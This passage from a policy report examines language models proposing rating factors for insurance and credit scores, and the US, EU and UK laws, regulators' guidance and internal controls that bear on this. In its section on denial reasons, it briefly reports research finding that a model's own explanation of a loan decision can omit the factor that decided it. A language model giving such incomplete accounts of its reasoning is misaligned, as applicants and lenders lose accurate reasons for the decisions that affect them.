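The last row follows from *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), in which the Supreme Court held that private plaintiffs cannot sue over disparate impact under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act.

### Homeowners' insurance and the McCarran-Ferguson Act

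The Fair Housing Act does not mention homeowners' insurance, but a buyer without insurance usually cannot get a mortgage. A federal appeals court in Chicago relied on this link in 1992 when it applied the Act to an insurer accused of avoiding Black neighbourhoods. In 1984, another appeals court had refused to apply the Act to insurance.

Even where the Act applies, an insurer can invoke the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, which leaves insurance regulation mainly to the states. The 1945 law says that a general federal law cannot "invalidate, impair, or supersede" a state law that regulates insurance. The Supreme Court explained in *Humana v. Forsyth* (1999) that a federal claim may proceed if it does not directly conflict with state regulation, frustrate a declared state policy or interfere with the state's administrative system.

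Courts have applied this test to insurance prices with different results. In 2003 an appeals court let customers challenge Allstate's use of credit scores. In 2008 another rejected a challenge to homeowners' premiums in Missouri, because a federal court would have had to second-guess rates that the state regulates. In a case about Farmers, a federal court asked the Texas Supreme Court what state law allowed, and was told in 2011 that insurers may price with race-neutral credit scores even if these have a racially disparate impact. A federal ban would therefore have conflicted with Texas law.

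Suppose a language model adds an unsupported surcharge for area Z to a homeowners' tariff. A federal claim against the surcharge would be consistent with the usual state rule that prices must reflect expected costs, so the two would have little direct conflict. The insurer could still argue, as in Missouri, that judging the rate is the state regulator's job. That argument is much stronger if Z predicts losses and state law explicitly permits territorial rating.

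Claims handling may be easier to challenge than prices, because regulators do not approve each claim decision. In 2023 a federal judge in Illinois let Black homeowners pursue part of a case alleging that State Farm's automated screening subjected their claims to more scrutiny.

Neither ECOA nor the Fair Housing Act covers car or life insurance. Section 1981, a much older civil rights statute, bars racial discrimination in all contracts, but it requires proof of intent.

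### Reasons for a denial

Lenders have another duty under ECOA, which the 2026 rule did not change. When a lender turns down a consumer's application, it must notify the applicant, normally within 30 days, and give the specific reasons or explain how to get them. Regulation B does not allow vague reasons, such as failing the lender's internal standards or not reaching the required score. The reasons must be the main factors that the lender actually scored.

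The official commentary describes one way to find them. The lender compares the applicant's points on each predictor with the average among people who scored at or just above the cut-off. The predictors on which the applicant fell furthest short are the reasons. In this invented example, a language model chose the four predictors:

| Predictor | Applicant's points | Average near the cut-off | Shortfall |
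|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 25 | 70 | 45 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 80 | 110 | 30 |
| Time in current job | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Missed payments | 120 | 125 | 5 |

The lender must name occupation, even though an applicant may not see how it relates to repaying a loan. The lender cannot cite missed payments instead just because they sound more reasonable. If a lender would be embarrassed to name a predictor in such a letter, it has good reason to test that predictor before using it.

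Explaining a low score to an applicant is easy when the language model only chose the predictors, because the finished score still has named inputs and known weights. It is much harder when the score uses embeddings. The lender cannot cite a number from an embedding as the reason in its letter, so it would need a reliable way to trace the score back to facts about the applicant.

The law requires a lender to give the actual reasons for its decision. When a language model makes the decision, its own explanation may not meet that requirement, because it can leave out the detail that changed the decision, as Arcuschin and colleagues found with religion in loan applications. A lender cannot be confident that the reasons in its letter are true unless it can measure what determined the decision. It is safer to calculate the reasons from the score and use the language model only to put them into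 plain English.

The notice also gives limited protection against unsupported predictors. Applicants learn which factor counted against them, but the lender does not have to explain why that factor matters or who chose it. Someone refused a loan because of their occupation would not learn that a language model had suggested the predictor, or whether the lender's data supported it. An applicant who accepts a counteroffer at a higher interest rate does not get ECOA's statement of reasons, so a predictor that only raises prices can go undetected for longer than one that leads to refusals.

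## Who answers for a predictor that a language model chose

The firm that uses a score is nearly always responsible for it, no matter who or what proposed its predictors. Insurance and lending laws bind insurers and lenders, and following a language model's advice is not a defence. But the firm may be responsible for a predictor that nobody there ever justified, because each person who handled it assumed that somebody else had.

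### How a predictor passes unchecked

In an invented example, a vendor sells motor insurers a "driver stability score". The vendor asked a language model which fields to include, and the model's choices included how often the driver has moved house. Nobody checked that field against claims data. The field probably correlates with age and national origin, because young people and recent immigrants tend to move more often. An insurer buys the score, its actuary signs the rate filing, and the regulator accepts it.

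| Party | What it can check | Why it may miss this predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the language model | How the model answers questions about risk in general | It has no claims data and may not know about the score |
| Vendor | The prompt, the answer and the rejected fields | It sells a single score, so it tests the score as a whole |
| Insurer | Its own claims | The vendor may keep the fields secret |
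| Actuary who signs | The vendor's documents and the score's fitted effect | The score as a whole predicts claims |
| Regulator | The filing, and whatever else it requests | The filing shows one column with good statistical support |

Suppose the score is the sum of two uncorrelated parts. The first is sound, with a standard deviation of 1 and an effect of 0.20 on the log scale of the tariff. The second is the house-moves field, with a standard deviation of 0.5 and no effect on claims. When the insurer fits the whole score as one column, its coefficient is

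0.20 × 1² / (1² + 0.5²) = 0.16.

With enough claims, that coefficient will be clearly different from zero, and everyone who reviews the column will accept it. Yet a driver whose moves add 0.5 to the score pays e^(0.16 × 0.5) = 1.083 times as much, or about 8 percent more, even though the moves are unrelated to claims. Fitting the two parts separately would give a coefficient of zero for moves and 0.20 for the other part, but the insurer can do that only if its contract entitles it to the parts.

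The developer knows the least about any one tariff, so holding it liable for this surcharge would make little sense. But only the developer can change the model's answer for every firm at once. US states are not currently pressing developers on this. *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* (Levy, 2026) reports that lawmakers have stepped back from broad bills, including efforts to hold developers accountable for bias, after governors vetoed or derailed them.

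The actuary has a professional duty as well as a legal one. ASOP No. 56, the US actuarial standard on modelling, lets an actuary rely on a model that someone else built, but expects the actuary to try to understand how it works and, where that is difficult, to disclose the extent of the reliance. This fits the vendor's score well, but fits less well if the actuary asked a chatbot for a list of fields. The chatbot is not the model that sets the price, and the actuary might see asking it as no different from consulting a textbook.

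Insurers usually say that a person checks what AI produces. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' financial strength, told state regulators in August 2026 that "a human is in the loop" is the answer he hears most consistently about governance. He hears it mostly in conversation and has seen little documentation, according to minutes published by the NAIC (2026). He added that a reviewer needs enough information, time and authority to question a result. A reviewer who sees only the finished shortlist of predictors, and not the prompt or the rejected fields, doesn't have enough information.

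### What the official texts cover

Most official texts on AI in insurance and lending concern systems that help make decisions about customers. A language model used only to design the score may last be used months before the first customer gets a price.

| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Does it reach a language model used only in design? |
|---|---|---|
| NAIC model bulletin | In use in roughly half of US states | Probably |
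| NAIC AI Risk Evaluation Supplement | Draft, tested in 12 states | Partly |
| NAIC framework for vendors | Draft | Clearly only if a vendor supplies it for pricing or underwriting |
| Connecticut proposal | Proposed | Probably only through the finished score |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Postponed to December 2027 | Yes, if the finished score is a high-risk AI system |
| UK review for the Financial Conduct Authority | Recommendations | No |

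In its model bulletin (December 2023), the NAIC reminds insurers that the usual laws apply to decisions affecting consumers that are "made or supported by" AI. This seems to cover a tariff built on a language model's shortlist. The NAIC also expects insurers to have a written programme for governing AI used "by or on behalf of the insurer", according to its summary of the bulletin, and the bulletin lists documents that a regulator may request. Insurers have the same legal obligations when the AI belongs to a vendor, according to the law firm Day Pitney's note *NAIC Adopts Revised Model Bulletin on AI* (2023).

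However, Green (2026) points out in *AI in the boardroom* that the bulletin sets expectations about process but does not require particular outcomes. An insurer could have a complete written programme and still be unable to explain why a particular predictor is in its tariff.

The AI Risk Evaluation Supplement turns the bulletin's principles into questions for examiners. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) explains that it isn't a certification, a rating system or a new law. In the draft it released at the end of August, the NAIC asks insurers to count their AI systems in each area of the business, including ratemaking, which covers the "development of manual rating factors". A system that suggests an answer to a person counts as "augmentation", and it has a direct consumer impact if its output could affect ratemaking. On that reading, an insurer should count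 a language model that proposed its rating factors.

But the draft also describes direct consumer impact as less applicable to internal analytics and back-office tools, and an insurer could put a chatbot in that category. The detailed questions about validation and testing cover only high-risk models "in production", and the insurer decides which models are high-risk. The insurer would report the finished GLM and leave out the language model. Another part of the draft lists 25 types of data, such as job history, income and geographic location, and includes questions about where each came from and how the model uses it, but not about who chose the data or why.

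Examiners can ask more relevant questions, such as whether someone independent of the developers validated a system and how the insurer oversees AI used by outside actuaries. States may also add their own questions, so an examiner could ask whether generative AI helped to choose any rating factor. The NAIC planned to consider a final version at its fall meeting. Hilton (2025) reports in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that trade groups have heavily criticized the project. In a letter the NAIC published, one commenter asked it to drop the list of data types as overly burdensome.

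A July 2026 draft framework by the NAIC (2026) would give regulators information about companies they do not normally supervise: vendors of data and models for property and casualty insurance. These vendors should hand over documentation, validation results, change logs and any bias tests when a regulator asks. A registry would show which insurers use which vendors. Insurers would stay responsible for complying with the law, according to Carlton Fields' *NAIC's Third-Party Data and Model Vendors Regulatory Framework Strikes Some Sour Notes*.

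This would help with the driver stability score, because the regulator could ask the vendor for the missing tests. But it might not apply to the developer of the language model. In an earlier draft, the NAIC (2025) defined a third party as an organization that engages with an insurer to provide data, models or model outputs for purposes such as pricing. A company that sells a general assistant could reply that it provides nothing specifically for pricing. Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting* (2026) reports that the working group was also considering comments that might narrow the conditions for registration.

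Connecticut's insurance department adopted its own version of the NAIC bulletin in February 2024 and added an annual certification, according to Day Pitney's *Connecticut Insurance Department Adopts NAIC Model AI Bulletin* (2024). It has now proposed ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims, along with mechanisms to halt unauthorized AI actions, according to *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 4 December 2026). If a language model only drew up a shortlist of predictors, there would be no action to halt. Ongoing testing could still catch the model's mistakes if the finished score counts as AI and the tests compare the score's predictors with claims.

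The EU's AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it is meant to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The Act does not list motor or home insurance as high-risk uses. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, examine their data for possible bias, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. A lender that builds a score for its own use is also a provider. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

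The Act is the only one of these texts that clearly requires information about design. Under its fourth annex, the documentation must describe how the provider developed the system, including any use of pre-trained systems or tools from third parties, and give the reasons for the main design choices. A lender that let a language model choose the predictors would have to record this. But the duty applies only if the finished score is itself an AI system. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude some uses of established methods such as logistic regression from the definition, so the Act might not cover a simple scorecard, even one designed entirely by a language model.

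In a review that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published in July 2026, Sheldon Mills looks at language models from the customer's side. Seers (2026), in *Financial Services' AI Dangers Highlighted by Regulator's Review*, reports that more than a quarter of UK consumers trust tools like ChatGPT for financial advice, and that few realize they lack the protections of regulated services. Mills recommended that the FCA consider, within three to six months, whether to change the boundary of what it regulates. The FCA doesn't have to act on this recommendation, and regulating the advice that chatbots give to consumers would not cover the advice they give to an insurer's pricing team.

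### Controls inside the firm

A firm does not have to wait for any of these rules. Each of the six controls below addresses a different failure.

| Control | Failure it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Approved list of candidate predictors | The model brings in a field that nobody has reviewed | A listed field can still be a proxy |
| Saved prompts, answers and model versions | Nobody can reconstruct where a predictor came from | A record of a choice does not justify it |
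| Written rationale and data support for each predictor | A plausible story takes the place of evidence | The data may be too few to settle the question |
| Review by someone who has not seen the model's suggestion | The reviewer approves a list because it looks sensible | The reviewer may share the model's assumptions |
| Retesting after a model update | An old audit no longer describes the model in use | Tests cover only the prompts the firm tried |
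| Disclosure in rate filings | The regulator sees only an ordinary GLM | The regulator needs the staff to follow it up |

The approved list works best if the firm enforces it with a program rather than an instruction. The program removes forbidden columns before the language model sees them and rejects any answer not on the list. The firm can still ask for new fields, but these should go to the people who maintain the list, not directly into the tariff.

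Imsirovic told regulators that a firm using generative AI should know which prompts it uses, because otherwise the output is harder to explain. For feature selection, the firm should also record all the candidate predictors and which ones were rejected, since the finished score won't show that a predictor was wrongly rejected. The firm has to save the model's answers, because developers retire old versions and it may be impossible to rerun the request when an examiner asks about it three years later.

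The written rationale should record the reason for using a predictor separately from the evidence for it. An entry for the construction workers' surcharge described earlier might record that a named model version proposed occupation, that 400 claims gave a multiplier of 1.15 with an interval of 1.04 to 1.27, and that the multiplier fell to 1.03 once sex was in the regression. The language model's remarks about early starts and heavy tools would go under reasons. If no evidence is recorded, the firm can still use the predictor temporarily, but a named person must sign for that decision and set a date for testing the predictor.

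An independent reviewer needs to choose predictors before seeing the language model's choices. Suppose the model picks 10 of 40 candidates. The reviewer gets the same 40 in a different order, picks 10, and only then compares the two lists. Two random lists would share 10 × 10 / 40 = 2.5 predictors on average. If the lists share seven, the reviewer and the model draw on similar knowledge or similar stereotypes. The comparison can't show which, so those seven still need support from claims data. The three that only the model picked are a good place to start checking, because no person has yet given a reason for them.

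Retesting a language model after an update matters less if the insurer used it once to design a tariff that is now fixed, because the update changes nobody's premium. The insurer needs to retest before it uses the model for the next tariff. But if a language model also reads claim notes or descriptions every day to fill in a predictor, an update can change prices overnight. Imsirovic suggests asking whether a company retests such a system when the vendor updates it. Some vendors give no notice of updates unless the contract requires it.

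If insurers disclosed a language model's role in their rate filings, which are often public, consumer groups and researchers could see which factors came from the model. They cannot learn this from an examination, because answers to the NAIC's supplement are confidential. Insurers will object that disclosure reveals their methods to competitors. A short statement of which predictors or weights a language model proposed, and what the insurer's own data show for each, would probably be enough.

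For a tariff with nine or ten factors, all of this takes a few pages and some hours of a second actuary's time. It is much harder for a score with thousands of columns, so a firm using one might keep full records only for predictors that noticeably affect prices or reveal a protected attribute.

### Banning, permitting or testing

Regulators can control predictors in three main ways. They can ban particular ones, permit only those on a list, or test the results.

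| Strategy | Main cost | What it misses | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban named predictors | Lost accuracy where a banned factor predicts claims | Proxies that nobody has named | States such as Michigan and New York |
| Approve a permitted list | Delay for useful new factors, and work for the regulator | Proxies already on the list | California's voters in 1988, and Consumer Watchdog |
| Test outcomes | Data on protected attributes, and disputes over methods and limits | Groups that nobody measures | Colorado's legislature |

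Insurers' groups tend to oppose all three where they go beyond the traditional cost standard.

Bans are easy to enforce, but they may achieve little against machine learning. Schwarcz told Green that denying AI the most intuitive proxies "causes the AI to locate less intuitive ones", repeating the argument of his paper with Prince. A language model that sees only a list of predictor names cannot search claims data for substitutes. But it can still suggest a familiar one, such as education in place of occupation, and the ban will have little effect if that substitute is lawful.

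A permitted list prevents this, because the substitute needs approval too. The regulator also reviews each factor once for the whole market, so it does not matter how many firms get the same bad suggestion from a language model. But the regulator has to be right about which factors it admits, and California's list includes a close proxy for age. A list of names also does not cover embeddings, whose numbers have no names to approve.

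Outcome tests work on any score, including one built from embeddings. They are the most demanding strategy in practice, and Colorado has been slow to settle its testing rules. The choice of test also matters, because a surcharge with no support in the insurer's data can pass several of the tests compared earlier.

None of the three strategies alone requires evidence for a predictor's weight. In most US states the cost standard already requires it, at least on paper. For a tariff with a few named factors, a permitted list and enforcement of the cost standard would probably catch more of a language model's mistakes than outcome tests would, and would need no data on race. For scores with very many inputs, or unnamed ones, testing outcomes seems unavoidable.

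### Would a human expert do better?

One objection to special controls is that actuaries bring the same assumptions. A language model learned its assumptions about risky districts and occupations from text that people wrote. If the assumptions are the same, it seems odd to require more evidence for a predictor chosen by a model than for one chosen by an actuary.

The evidence on whether people or language models are more biased is mixed and indirect. Some of the models in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* had racial gaps at least as large as the one measured in real lending, while the models in the pain-management study mostly lacked the disparities found in people. Neither study was about choosing predictors. Nobody seems to have published a direct test, which would give actuaries and language models the same list of candidate predictors and compare both sets of choices with insurance claims.

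A language model is easier to supervise than an actuary in one respect. An auditor can ask it the same question 100 times, hide the field names and see what changes. An actuary who has already seen that a field is called "postcode" can't judge it as if they hadn't. But an actuary can lose their licence, and can remember why last year's factor failed.

The usual reply to the objection is that one language model can repeat its error across many firms. If the errors of n advisers all have a correlation of ρ with each other, averaging their answers reduces random error only as much as averaging this many independent answers would:

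n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Zou and Liu found that the correlation ρ between repeated answers from one language model was at least 0.93, and that switching models barely lowered it. At a correlation of 0.95, 20 firms' answers are equivalent to about 1.05 independent ones. Nobody has measured the correlation between actuaries' answers, but 20 answers would be equivalent to 1.9 independent ones if it were 0.5, and to 4.2 if it were 0.2.

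The correlation matters to customers even if the average error rate is the same. Suppose each of 20 insurers has a 10 percent chance of adding an unsupported surcharge for area Z. On average, two of them will do so, whether they err independently or together. If they err independently, a resident of Z who asks three of them for quotes has a 0.1 percent chance of finding the surcharge in all three. If they all follow the same model, the chance is 10 percent, and getting more quotes does not lower it.

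There is still little evidence that this happens in insurance. Zou and Liu measured errors in experiments, not in tariffs. Imsirovic warned regulators that if many insurers rely on the same provider, a single weakness can affect them all at once, and Mills raised a similar concern about banks and insurers in Britain. Neither gives an example of a predictor that spread this way. Insurers also shared sources, such as industry loss costs and competitors' tariffs, long before language models existed. But those sources are based on insurance claims, and a regulator can inspect them.

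Competition should remove some shared errors. An insurer that drops an unsupported surcharge in Z can win profitable customers there. But it has to notice the error first, and it has little reason to look if its own model, its consultant's model and every competitor's tariff agree.

One advantage of a shared model is that a regulator could audit it once for all insurers. The regulator could give each major new model a standard list of candidate predictors, compare its choices with pooled industry claims data, and publish the predictors that the model picks more often than the data support. Insurers would still have to test their own tariffs, but a small insurer with 50 relevant claims could learn from the published results which suggestions to distrust, which it could not learn from its own data.
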